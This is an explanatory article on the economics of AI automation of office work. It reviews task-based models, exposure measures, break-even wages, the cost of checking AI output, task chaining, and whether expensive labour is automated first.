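# Which white-collar jobs AI automates first, and how well costs and benefits predict the order

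## What does it mean for a job to be exposed to AI?

Economists have long studied which work machines take over first and what happens to the workers they replace. A common view is that AI will start with white-collar work, which some writers call cognitive work. This covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, whose output is mostly information or decisions. The argument is that an hour of a lawyer's time costs more than an hour of a cleaner's, so saving it is worth more. The software that might save the lawyer's time also costs little to copy, while a robot that could replace the cleaner would be expensive and clumsy.

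This answer is fairly new. In 2013, the best-known forecast still put low-paid workers at the greatest risk and lawyers among the safest.

### A job is a bundle of tasks

Paralegals, for example, support lawyers and mostly work in law firms. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, an August 2025 profile of the occupation, lists eight typical duties: investigating the facts of a case, researching the law, organising documents, drafting letters and contracts, obtaining affidavits, helping at trials, filing papers with courts, and calling clients and witnesses to arrange interviews. Technically these duties have little in common. Drafting a confirmation letter means turning some text into other text, while setting up equipment in a courtroom is physical work.

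Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each a different kind of work. Much of the literature builds on *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which takes a "machine's-eye" view of work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation, passing on information or sorting out a discrepancy. When machines take over some of a job's tasks, whether the job disappears too depends on which tasks they were and what the employer does with the rest.

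Most research on AI exposure starts from O*NET, a free database of American occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. The current version holds 18,838 task statements, roughly twenty for each occupation it describes in detail, along with ratings of how important each task is and how often workers do it. The Voorhees Center's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* summarises the 2022 ratings for paralegals, which show how much the frequency of tasks can vary within one job. Paralegals prepare legal documents daily and meet clients and other professionals more than once a week, but they may prepare for a trial, for instance by organising the exhibits, only a few times a year.

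Workers and occupational experts supply these ratings, and O*NET updates them slowly. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release included new task ratings for 205 of the 912 occupations with this type of data. The other ratings describe jobs as people did them at some earlier date, in some cases probably before anyone in the occupation had used a language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text and can then write, summarise and program). The ratings also do not record whether a machine could do the task, so researchers have to judge that themselves.

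### Exposure, automation and displacement

Exposure is the result of adding it. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up substantially:

exposure = tasks AI could do or substantially speed up ÷ all tasks in the job

By a rough count, paralegals are highly exposed to AI. Current software can do or greatly speed up five of the bureau's eight paralegal duties, or about 63 percent. These are legal research, organising documents, drafting, filing and probably making scheduling calls. Weighting the duties by hours would presumably raise the figure, since paralegals handle documents daily but trials are rare.

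The figure is not a forecast of job loss, and it counts both automation, where AI does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation, where AI helps the worker do it. A law firm automates a task when it has software sort ten thousand documents and nobody checks the result. A paralegal who asks for a first draft of a contract and then corrects it is using AI for augmentation. The same program can be used either way on the same task.

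A job can be exposed to AI without displacement, which means workers losing jobs or hours because machines took over their tasks. As a hypothetical example, suppose the five exposed duties fill 60 percent of a paralegal's week, and software halves the time they take. The same work now needs 70 percent of the hours, so a firm with ten paralegals could manage with seven. It could also keep all ten if it found 43 percent more work for them (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), which is plausible if cheaper legal help brings in clients who currently go without. Exposure scores don't measure how much more of a service customers buy when its price falls, which economists call demand elasticity.

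The official outlook for real paralegals falls somewhere between those cases. In its August 2025 profile, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected almost no growth, from 376,200 jobs in 2024 to 376,800 in 2034, and named AI among the technologies that may limit demand. It still expected about 39,300 openings a year, most of them to replace people who retire or move to other occupations. Truity's *Paralegal or Legal Assistant*, a career site's page that appears to repeat the bureau's older text, gives an earlier projection of 14 percent growth from 2021 to 2031. The weaker outlook might affect beginners looking for a first job but not paralegals already in work.

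In *Expertise*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Autor and Thompson (2026) complain that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss, when it matters which tasks are automated as well as how many. If machines take over a quarter of an occupation's tasks and those are the expert ones, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises while pay stalls or falls. If they are the easy ones, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people qualify, so pay rises while employment stalls or falls.

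Between 1980 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by 249 percent, compared with 49 percent for other occupations, while their hourly pay grew slightly more slowly than other workers' (16 percent against 20). The number of proofreaders fell by 60 percent, but the pay of those who remained rose by 44 percent. The obvious explanation is that satellite navigation replaced the driver's scarce skill, knowing the streets, while spell-checkers took over the proofreader's dullest work, although the taxi figures also reflect new passengers brought in by ride-hailing apps. A single exposure score would not show whether technology had replaced the skilled or the routine part of a job. For paralegals, the effect may likewise depend on whether software takes over the legal research or the filing.

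Pay depends on one more thing, which is how much the whole economy gains. Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, sets this out with a model he developed with the economist Daron Acemoglu. In its simplest form,

change in a group's real wage = growth in total output − share of the group's tasks lost to automation

where both changes are in logarithms, so roughly percentages. A group that loses 10 percent of its tasks while output grows by 10 percent ends up about where it began. The simple form leaves out what Restrepo calls ripples: displaced workers move into other people's tasks and push down pay there too. Allowing for that, he estimates that about half of the burden of past computer automation landed on workers other than the ones it hit directly.

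### How the expectation reversed

Autor and colleagues wanted to know why computers seemed to raise the demand for educated workers. Their answer was that computers follow rules. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed instructions, as the Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns from punched cards. Many ordinary tasks aren't routine in this sense, because the people who do them can't explain how. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." Its example is driving through city traffic, which most adults could do but nobody could write down as a program.

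Crossing routine against nonroutine, and information work against manual work, gave them four predictions:

| | Routine tasks | Nonroutine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Information work** | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller service: computers largely replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make workers more productive |
| **Manual work** | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers largely replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

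Behind the table is a small model. Output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because L_R and C simply add up, a computer is a perfect stand-in for a routine worker, and the pay for a unit of routine work can't stay above the price of the computing that does the same. As that price falls, firms buy more C. Nonroutine workers then have more to work with and become more valuable. So the cost of the machine was part of the theory from the start, but it only had a say over tasks that a machine could do at all.

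Autor and colleagues tested this on job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the forerunner of today's database, matched to census and survey data on workers from 1960 to 1998. They scored each kind of task by percentile relative to the 1960 workforce. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine information work fell from 53 to 44, and the average for nonroutine work with other people rose from 51 to 62. The shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and they were small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. They estimated that their model could account for 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers after 1970.

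Restrepo's later estimates show the same groups of workers losing out. He finds that between 1980 and 2016, the average American worker lost 15 percent of their initial tasks to computer-driven automation and workers who had never been to college lost 25 percent, while degree-holders were largely shielded. Much of this happened in offices. Among women without degrees, the share working in routine office jobs such as payroll, record-keeping and order-taking fell from 55 to 35 percent.

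Ten years after the routine-task paper, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) argued that, with enough data, machines could learn nonroutine tasks too, and that only three bottlenecks remained: perception and handling of objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each by hand as automatable or not. They described every occupation with nine ratings from the Labor Department's database, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Then they trained a statistical classifier on the 70 and used it to assign a probability of computerisation to all 702.

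Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 0.7, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Data entry clerks scored 0.99, paralegals 0.94 and truck drivers 0.79. Electricians scored 0.15, application software developers 0.04 and lawyers 0.035. Risk fell steeply as pay and education rose. They concluded that computers would mainly replace low-skill, low-wage workers.

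In tests, Frey and Osborne's classifier reproduced hand labels it hadn't seen quite well (0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). That shows the labels were consistent, but not that they were right. Paralegals and lawyers were both among the 70 hand-labelled jobs, paralegals as automatable and lawyers as not, so their scores mostly reflect those labels. The forecast also covered only technical capability. Frey and Osborne left out wages, the price of machines and regulation, though they noted that firms may not bother with labour-saving inventions where labour is cheap. By that reasoning, firms had a good economic reason not to automate some of the low-paid jobs at the top of the list.

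The forecast put office and administrative support in the first wave of automation, alongside transport and factory work, and that part has aged well. But it also predicted that creative and intellectual work would be automated last, which now looks wrong. It gave writers and authors a 0.038 probability of automation, and language models now write fluently.

Restrepo's explanation draws on Polanyi. Earlier software needed someone to spell out the rules, but a language model learns know-how from examples, including what people could never put into words. This exposes work that computers had not taken over, much of it done by people with degrees. Autor and colleagues noted the possibility in a 2003 footnote, which describes neural networks, the technology behind today's models, as under development and of little importance so far. Exposure rankings made since 2023 mostly place well-paid office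 work above manual work.

### Expensive labour or easy tasks?

People often conflate two explanations for why AI might automate office work first. The first is that office labour is expensive, so automating it saves more money. The second is that office tasks are easier to automate, because they consist largely of text and numbers already on a computer, and reasoning tends to be easier for machines than seeing and moving (Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec).

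Employers might automate some work first because it is expensive or because software can do it easily. Comparing lawyers with cleaners can't separate these explanations, because lawyers' work is both better paid and easier for software to do. Low-paid office work is a better test. In May 2024 the median secretary or administrative assistant earned $47,460 a year, a little under the $49,500 median for all occupations, and the median lawyer earned $151,160. If pay determines the order, employers should automate the lawyer's tasks first. If ease does, they should automate the secretary's tasks at least as early, despite the smaller saving. Surgery is also a useful test, because it is well paid but needs hands.

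Before language models, the office work that computers took over was mostly clerical work done by people without degrees, which suggests that ease of automation matters more than labour cost in determining which jobs are automated first. But that software could only follow rules, so it couldn't do a lawyer's thinking, however much the lawyer was paid. A language model can attempt both a secretary's letter and a lawyer's brief, so labour cost may now affect which is automated first.

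## When does it pay to automate a task?

Even when a language model can write both the secretary's letter and the lawyer's brief, using it saves an employer money only if it costs less than the worker. Economists have a simple rule for that comparison, but it leaves out several costs that matter in an office.

### The threshold rule

In models that treat the economy as a collection of tasks, each task goes to whichever does it more cheaply, a worker or a machine. Joseph Zeira used the idea in 1998, and Acemoglu and Restrepo developed it in 2018. A recent version comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. Apart from a term for the general growth of knowledge, their rule is

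cost of a task = the smaller of w ÷ a_L and r ÷ a_K

where w is the hourly wage, a_L is how much of the task a worker gets done in an hour, r is the hourly cost of the machine and a_K is how much the machine gets done in an hour.

Automating a task pays when software does it at a lower cost per unit than a worker, whose cost per unit is hourly pay divided by hourly output. For example, a worker who earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour costs $3 per invoice. Software that costs $40 an hour to run and processes a hundred invoices an hour costs 40 cents per invoice, so it is the cheaper option. A colleague who earns $60 an hour but processes thirty invoices an hour costs only $2 per invoice, so software would have to be cheaper to replace the colleague than to replace the first worker.

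Rearranged, the rule gives the task to the machine when

a_K ÷ a_L > r ÷ w

The left side measures how good machines are at the task relative to people. If we rank all tasks by that number, the right side is the cut-off above which machines do every task. As machines get cheaper, the cut-off falls and they take over the next tasks in the ranking.

In the basic version of their model, Korinek and colleagues assume that everyone in cognitive occupations earns the same wage. The cut-off for when automation pays is then the same for every office task, so the order depends only on how good machines are at each one. Wages can affect the order only where workers earn different amounts, as they do in real offices.

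### The break-even wage

The rule reduces everything about the machine to one hourly cost. An office that uses AI also has to pay for checking the output, for the mistakes that checking misses, and for set-up and maintenance. Set-up and maintenance cost about the same whether the office uses the system ten times a year or ten thousand.

If a worker does the task by hand, it costs the wage times the hours it takes. If AI does it, the firm pays the wage times the hours of checking, plus the running cost, the expected cost of errors and a share of the fixed cost. Setting the two equal and solving for the wage gives the break-even wage, the hourly labour cost above which automating the task saves money:

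break-even wage = (running cost + expected error cost + fixed cost per task) ÷ (labour hours per task − checking hours)

The expected error cost is the chance of an error times the damage it does, counting only errors beyond those the worker would have made. The formula assumes that the checker earns as much as the worker who used to do the task. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the denominator is zero and automation doesn't pay at any wage.

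In this invented example, a task takes one hour by hand. AI does it for $2, a person spends 0.2 hours checking the result, and there is a 1 percent chance that a $300 error slips through. The system has a fixed cost of $50,000 a year, and the firm does the task 5,000 times a year. Apart from checking, each task costs $2 for the AI, $3 for expected errors and $10 for the fixed cost, or $15 in total. The firm saves 0.8 hours of labour per task, so the break-even wage is $15 ÷ 0.8 = $18.75 an hour.

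Now compare a clerk who costs $25 an hour with an analyst who costs $75, and change one number at a time:

| | Break-even wage | Yearly saving, $25 clerk | Yearly saving, $75 analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tasks, $300 error | $18.75 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| 500 tasks, $300 error | $131.25 | −$42,500 | −$22,500 |
| 50,000 tasks, $300 error | $7.50 | $700,000 | $2,700,000 |
| 5,000 tasks, $30,000 error | $390 | −$1,460,000 | −$1,260,000 |

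In the first row, the AI costs $15 per task for both workers. It frees $20 of the clerk's time and $60 of the analyst's, for net savings of $5 and $45. The analyst earns three times as much as the clerk, but the net saving is nine times as large. This is the argument for automating expensive work first, and it is strongest when the time freed on cheap work is worth barely more than the AI costs.

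It holds only if the two tasks differ only in pay. At 500 tasks a year, neither is worth automating. A firm with 50,000 clerk's tasks and 5,000 analyst's tasks saves $700,000 by automating the clerks' work and $225,000 by automating the analysts', so it should probably start with the clerks' work. Its wage bill (hourly cost times hours) is $1.25 million for the clerks' task and $375,000 for the analysts'. Higher volume also spreads the fixed cost over more tasks, which lowers the break-even wage to $7.50.

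Expensive errors can matter more than either. If a mistake costs $30,000, automating the analyst's task pays only if AI makes fewer than one mistake in 625 tasks, and automating the clerk's pays only if it makes fewer than one in 3,750. Mistakes are often more expensive in better-paid work, so the jobs where automation could save the most may also have the highest break-even wage.

The wage in the formula is that of the person who does the task, however easy the task is. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture at a professor's rate of pay. The university could hire someone cheaper, but the professor would have to stop the lecture to find that person and explain the work, which would take more time than it saved. Well-paid jobs therefore contain plenty of simple work paid at a high wage.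 A machine that can do only the simple parts of a lawyer's job may still save money, because those parts are paid at the lawyer's rate.

### Fixed costs and scale

The fullest attempt to make this calculation for real jobs predates the wide use of today's language models and covers computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, went through the Labor Department's list of tasks by hand and found 414 in American businesses that computer vision might do, such as inspecting goods for damage or reading medical scans. They surveyed people who knew each job about how accurate a worker had to be. They used the answers to estimate how much data and computing an equally accurate system would need, then compared the system's cost over five years with the pay of the people doing the task.

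Most of the cost was fixed. Svanberg and colleagues put the price of building a system at $1,765,000 and maintaining it at $242,840 a year, before data and computing. Their example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6 percent of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled. A camera that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far too little to pay for itself. They define the "minimum viable scale" as the amount of work at which the machine's average cost falls to the worker's. In the office illustration, it is about 3,300 tasks a year for the clerk and 900 for the analyst.

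"Beyond AI Exposure" found that 36 percent of jobs had at least one task exposed to computer vision, but only 8 percent had one worth automating. Vision tasks made up 1.6 percent of what American businesses spent on labour, and firms would have saved money by automating 23 percent of that, or 0.4 percent of all pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If a single system could do a given task for every employer in the country, the share worth automating would rise from 23 to 88 percent.

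Making systems cheaper raised the share worth automating less than sharing them did. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share reached 49 percent. The system cost that firms could justify ranged from less than $1,000 for some tasks to more than $100 million for others. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the same research, describes the worthwhile tasks as well paid, a large part of each worker's day, or done by many workers in one firm. It predicts that large organisations with many well-paid people on one task will automate first, and that low-paid work and small firms will follow as costs fall. Pay affects this order only as one part of the wage bill.

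The estimates are rough. Svanberg and colleagues took the engineering cost from one case study of a forecasting project and applied it to all 414 tasks. Their accuracy formula came from systems that were at most 95 percent accurate, yet about 40 percent of the tasks needed more than that. Their measures explained 10.9 percent of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations between 2010 and 2020, compared with 10.7 percent for the best earlier measures. This is a weak test of the cost model because the regression also included plain exposure, and few firms would have been replacing workers with computer vision in those years.

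*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same team, allows for firms automating only part of a task. In its model, the cost of an AI system rises ever more steeply as the system nears perfect accuracy, while the labour it saves rises more or less steadily. A firm may therefore do best to stop at a fairly good system and let people handle the uncertain cases. When each firm builds its own system, an estimated 10.8 percent of vision-task pay is worth automating, 2.4 percent fully and 8.4 percent partly. That is about half the earlier figure for much the same tasks, which gives some idea of how much these estimates depend on the model.

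The share rises to 96.7 percent when firms in the same industry group share one system, and to 99.6 percent when the whole economy does. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures seem to support this only at small scale, because in the economy-wide case firms would fully automate tasks that account for 95.8 percent of vision-task pay.

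A task's complexity also matters. Airport security screeners spend about 24 percent of their time on vision tasks, and nearly all of that is worth automating at the industry level because the software has to distinguish only a few kinds of object. Zoologists spend 13 percent of their time on vision tasks, but less than half of that is worth automating because identifying animals can involve more than 250 categories.

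Li and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to language models, whose performance also improves with diminishing returns, but they measure only vision. Svanberg and colleagues expected language to be cheaper to automate because language models carry over between settings better than vision models do and firms already hold a great deal of text. The team thought specialised knowledge would still require customisation. Some newer exposure scores include cost from the start. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which scores tasks country by country, counts a task as exposed only if current technology can do a meaningful part of it at "sufficient quality, reliability, and effective cost". A task either meets this cost condition or fails it, so the score doesn't give a break-even wage.

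A language model that millions of people rent is already close to the economy-wide case. Its developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers, and each firm pays only to connect the model to its own files, test it and teach people to use it. Fixed costs should therefore hold back automation less in office work than they did in the bakery. Errors and the need to check for them are more likely obstacles.

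### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on automation, because computing gets cheaper every year and human attention does not. They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

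A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good, and is responsible for it all that time. Experienced people can judge sooner, which lowers the cost of checking, but they are also paid more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, checking costs more when a more experienced person does it.

A firm can automate a task safely only if the machine costs less than the worker and checking the output costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it, given what the task is worth. When the machine is cheap but checking is too expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate anyway and use the output unchecked. They call this the "Runaway Risk Zone". They also suggest that checking costs explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first popular uses of AI, since a person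 can judge these in seconds.

In the office illustration, suppose that only a $75 supervisor can check the clerk's task. Each check then costs $15 instead of $5, which raises the total cost of the AI route to $30. The firm now does better to keep the clerk, whose wage is still $25.

Suppose instead that skipping the check raises the chance of a $300 error from 1 to 3 percent. The extra errors cost an average of $6 per task. A clerk's check costs $5 and an analyst's costs $15, so the firm would check the clerk's work but not the analyst's, unless an error in the analyst's work cost more than $750.

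Whether automation pays also depends on who bears the cost of mistakes. With a $30,000 error, the break-even wage was $390, but only because the firm bore the loss. If the loss falls on a customer who can't trace it or can't sue, the break-even wage drops to $15 and the firm gains by automating both tasks. Liability rules can therefore change which tasks firms automate, even if the technology and wages stay the same.

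The argument is theoretical and depends on checking staying slow, though Catalini and colleagues accept that it often won't. They think machines can do the checking where a test can settle whether the work is right, as with much software. People are left with work whose quality no test captures, which probably includes much management and legal advice. The paper warns against using one AI to check another on such work, because both may miss the same errors.

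### Checking several steps at once

Firms can also reduce checking by having AI do several steps in a row and reviewing only the final output. Demirer and colleagues describe production as a sequence of steps (what most of the literature calls tasks). In their example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. The AI could do the middle three steps, and the data scientist would check only the draft. Finding and analysing the data are then automated, while drafting is augmented because a person still reviews the result.

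They call such a run of steps a chain. An attempt succeeds only if the AI gets every step right, and the worker repeats it until it does, so

expected human time = time to prompt and check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the chance that the AI gets that step right. A longer chain fails more often but still needs only one check per attempt. Take three steps, with times in arbitrary units:

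| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | Chance AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 0.9 |

If a firm decided on each step separately, it would give only the last one to AI. With AI, the first step would take 25 ÷ 0.95 = 26.3 units instead of 25, and the middle one 11.7 instead of 6. The total would be 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units. If the AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the last, the total is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The AI ends up doing the middle step, which it fails 70 percent of the time, because a person doing that step would have to review the first one too.

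The order of the steps can matter as much as their difficulty. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, using AI never lowers the total below the 28 units it takes to do everything by hand. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, one check covers both and the total falls to about 24. An exposure score would be the same in both cases.

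This also means that steady improvement in AI can have sudden effects. In a two-step example, a firm uses no AI until the AI's quality passes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then uses AI for the easy step alone, and further improvement saves a little more time on that step. At about 0.92, chaining both steps becomes worthwhile, so the firm reorganises the work and also automates the step that had always been manual.

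Two assumptions may make chains look better than they are in practice: that the worker always notices a failure, and that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking one step. A worker might well approve a polished report without noticing that the AI used the wrong data two steps earlier. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining is still worthwhile if each extra step adds some checking time, provided it adds less than the step would take on its own. Undetected errors are a bigger problem, and would raise the expected error cost in the break-even formula.

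To look for chains in real work, Demirer and colleagues combined the Labor Department's task lists with human ratings of what AI could do and records of what people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. The task lists have no order, so they asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible one. Tasks done with AI tended to be next to each other, in runs that averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the order was shuffled at random. In a second dataset, where practitioners had recorded the order of steps in business processes, runs averaged 1.16, also longer than expected by chance.

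In the occupational data, among similar tasks in different jobs, those that came just before or after a task involving AI were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI themselves. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps were more scattered used less AI.

The evidence fits the theory but doesn't show that chaining is the cause. The usage records don't show whether a person checked the work between two neighbouring tasks, and neighbouring tasks may simply resemble each other. Runs average 1.45 tasks, so most AI use covers a single task with its own check. Longer chains would lower the break-even wage for cheap and expensive work alike. In the office illustration, one check for every two tasks lowers the break-even wage from $18.75 to $16.67, if the errors simply add up.

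## Does expensive labour get automated first?

If two tasks cost the same to automate, a firm saves more by automating the one with the more expensive workers. Economists have built models on this idea and tested them with data on American jobs and pay since 1971 and on patents from around the world. The results mostly suggest that expensive labour attracts automation, but they give much less support to the claim that the best-paid jobs are automated first.

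### Training makes labour expensive

The clearest version of the argument comes from Feng and Graetz (2015), in *Rise of the Machines*. They separate two things that can make a task hard. Engineering complexity is how hard it is to build a machine that does the task, whatever its difficulty for people. The training requirement is how long a person needs to learn it. Bookkeeping takes people years to learn but is simple for a machine, while almost anyone can look after a child and a machine that could do so would be extremely complex. Their examples are:

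| | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Little or no training** | Crushing rocks, preparing fast food | Receiving customers, driving a car | Childcare, planning events |
| **Training needed** | Bookkeeping, weaving | Pre-trial legal research, trading stocks | Arguing a legal case, designing fashion |

From left to right, the work gets harder for machines in both rows, but it takes people longer to learn only in the bottom row.

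In the model, a firm that automates a task spends part of its money adapting a general-purpose machine to it. A worker in the bottom row spends part of a working life learning the task. The cost of one unit of output is then

machine: m ÷ (1 − cσ)

worker, no training needed: v

worker, training needed: v ÷ (1 − σ/s)

where σ is the task's complexity, m and v are what the machine and the worker would cost without any design or training, c is the design cost for each unit of complexity, and s is how easily the worker learns.

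Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is $12, v is $20, c is 0.8 and s is 2.5, and that two tasks both have a complexity of 0.6. The machine costs $23.08 per unit on either task. A worker costs $20 per unit on the task that needs no training and $26.32 on the one that does. The firm therefore automates the task that needs training and keeps a worker on the other, even though both are equally hard for the machine.

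Cheaper machines widen the gap between trained and untrained tasks. If c falls to 0.7 and wages stay the same, the highest complexity worth automating rises from 0.5 to 0.57 for untrained tasks and from 0.71 to 0.87 for trained ones. Feng and Graetz also tried a version in which the machine has a large one-off cost. They could solve it only numerically, but firms again had more reason to automate the trained tasks.

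Feng and Graetz's real-world example is fast food. Cooking it takes a few simple steps in a controlled kitchen, and a machine that could do it already existed when they wrote. Restaurants still used people, while factories were automating assembly work that was arguably more complex. This is puzzling under Autor and colleagues' division of tasks into routine and nonroutine, because cooking burgers looks routine. Feng and Graetz argue that restaurants kept using people because kitchen staff need almost no training and so cost little, which means a machine would save little money.

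In the same model, the best-paid workers are protected from automation. Lawyers and researchers do work that takes long training and is also complex for machines. Feng and Graetz assume that the most able people learn complex tasks more easily than engineers can design machines to do them (in the formulas, 1/s is smaller than c). The cost of a machine therefore rises faster with complexity than the cost of a worker, and beyond some point the worker is cheaper despite the years of training. Firms mostly replace people in the middle, such as clerks and production workers, some of whom move up to harder work while others move down into jobs that need no training. Feng and Graetz accept that the protection at the top weakens as machines get cheaper to design.

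To test this, they measured how long a typical worker needs to become proficient in each American occupation, counting vocational schooling and learning on the job but not general education. They compared training-time ratings matched to workers in 1971 with those matched to workers in 2007. Occupations that had needed a moderate amount of training in 1971 lost employment share, as the model predicts. Their training times also fell, while those of the occupations needing the least and most training stayed about the same on average. The occupations with large falls in training time included insurance adjusters, air traffic controllers and several kinds of engineer.

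Online retailers' warehouses are an example. Storing goods so that people could find them again used to take some training. Software now decides where everything goes and sends instructions to a handheld device, so the worker only has to walk, lift and pack.

Jobs and pay also grew more slowly where training times fell. If training time fell 10 percent further in one occupation than in another, total hours grew about 3 percent less and pay about 0.7 percent less. The later journal article, *Training Requirements, Automation, and Job Polarisation* (Feng and Graetz, 2020), adds a measure of engineering complexity. It finds that training and complexity together account for much of the job polarisation in the United States between 1980 and 2008, meaning the shift in employment towards the top and bottom of the pay scale.

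This evidence is indirect, because it shows where work disappeared but not which employers bought machines or why. Moving mid-skilled work abroad could leave much the same pattern, and the model leaves out foreign trade. The 1971 and 2007 ratings also come from two different databases, so some of the change in training times may come from differences in how the raters worked.

### Low wages protect low-paid work

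Feng and Graetz treat training as the reason some labour is expensive. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, ask when labour is too cheap to be worth replacing. They think polarisation happened partly because machines couldn't do low-paid manual work or high-paid abstract work, which is the usual explanation, and partly because low wages made the manual work unprofitable to automate.

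They line up all tasks from the simplest to the most complex, and all workers from the least to the most skilled. More skilled workers have an advantage in more complex tasks. Machines can in principle do anything, but their advantage over any given worker changes direction at most once along the line. As a result, machines take over one unbroken stretch of tasks. That stretch lies somewhere in the middle if machines are relatively weakest at the two ends, and if at the bottom

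w ÷ a_L < r ÷ a_K

This is the threshold rule from the previous section, with the same letters, applied to the least skilled worker and the simplest task.

Suppose a worker paid $12 an hour and a machine that costs $15 an hour can each finish ten units of the simplest task in an hour. The worker costs $1.20 per unit and the machine $1.50, so the worker keeps the job. A minimum wage of $16 raises the worker's cost to $1.60 per unit, and the firm switches to the machine.

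The condition can hold because the machine is bad at the task or because the worker is cheap. Either would keep low-paid jobs from being automated, so the pattern of job losses can't show which is responsible. A minimum wage helps separate them because it changes the price of labour but not the machine. In the model, a high enough minimum wage moves automation from the middle of the line to the bottom. A shortage of low-skilled workers can do the same by raising their pay. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite an earlier study of the United States' exclusion of about half a million Mexican farmworkers, after which farms replaced labour with capital.

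They also fitted the model to the American wage distribution of 1980 and to estimates of how automation had changed it by 2016. They then raised the model's minimum wage from $10.35, the average across states in 2022, to $16.10, the level in Washington, DC. Pay rose by up to 10 percent at the bottom of the distribution and fell by up to 5 percent at the top. Firms automated more low-skill tasks, and employment fell by about 10 percent, with all the losses among the lowest-skilled workers. The size of that drop depends heavily on the assumption of a competitive labour market, in which a minimum wage puts some people out of work.

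Low wages protect the simplest tasks from automation only for a time. As machines get cheaper, automation spreads from the middle toward both simpler and more complex tasks. Under the conditions that best fit the American data, it eventually reaches the simplest task. After that, cheaper machines hurt the lowest-paid workers most, and pay gaps widen all the way up the scale. The predicted order is therefore mid-level tasks first, then the simplest, and the most complex last.

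The model places all workers on a single scale, which in the fitted version is their position in the pay distribution. It therefore treats a secretary and a delivery driver who earn the same as identical, so it can't show whether office work is automated before manual work of equal pay. Feng and Graetz had made a related objection to single-scale models. The low-paid jobs that grew were largely personal services, which need little training but are very hard for machines to do, so they don't belong at the simple end of a scale of complexity. Acemoglu and Loebbing show that a mix of manual and abstract skills can fit on one scale, but this still loses the distinction between manual and abstract work, which matters most for comparing offices with warehouses.

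### Jobs that pay above the going rate

High pay can reflect training or scarce skills, but some jobs also pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere. Economists call the difference a worker rent. It can come from a union contract, a licensing rule, bargaining power, or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms are more likely to automate these jobs.

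In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the wage in a job is a base wage, which the worker could get in a job without rents, multiplied by a premium. The firm compares the full wage with the cost of the machine. To isolate the effect of the premium, they assume that new machines are "neutral", meaning that among workers of the same kind, the jobs that machines become able to do pay the same rents, on average, as the jobs they can't do. Firms still automate the jobs with larger rents, because they save more by doing so.

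Automating expensive labour first can be wasteful. Suppose two equally difficult jobs employ the same sort of people, but one pays $30 an hour and the other pays $40 because of a union contract. A machine could do either job for $35 an hour. The firm paying $40 replaces its workers and saves $5 an hour on each. Those workers then take jobs where their time is worth $30 an hour. The economy is now spending $35 on a machine to free up $30 worth of labour, so it loses $5 an hour for each worker replaced.

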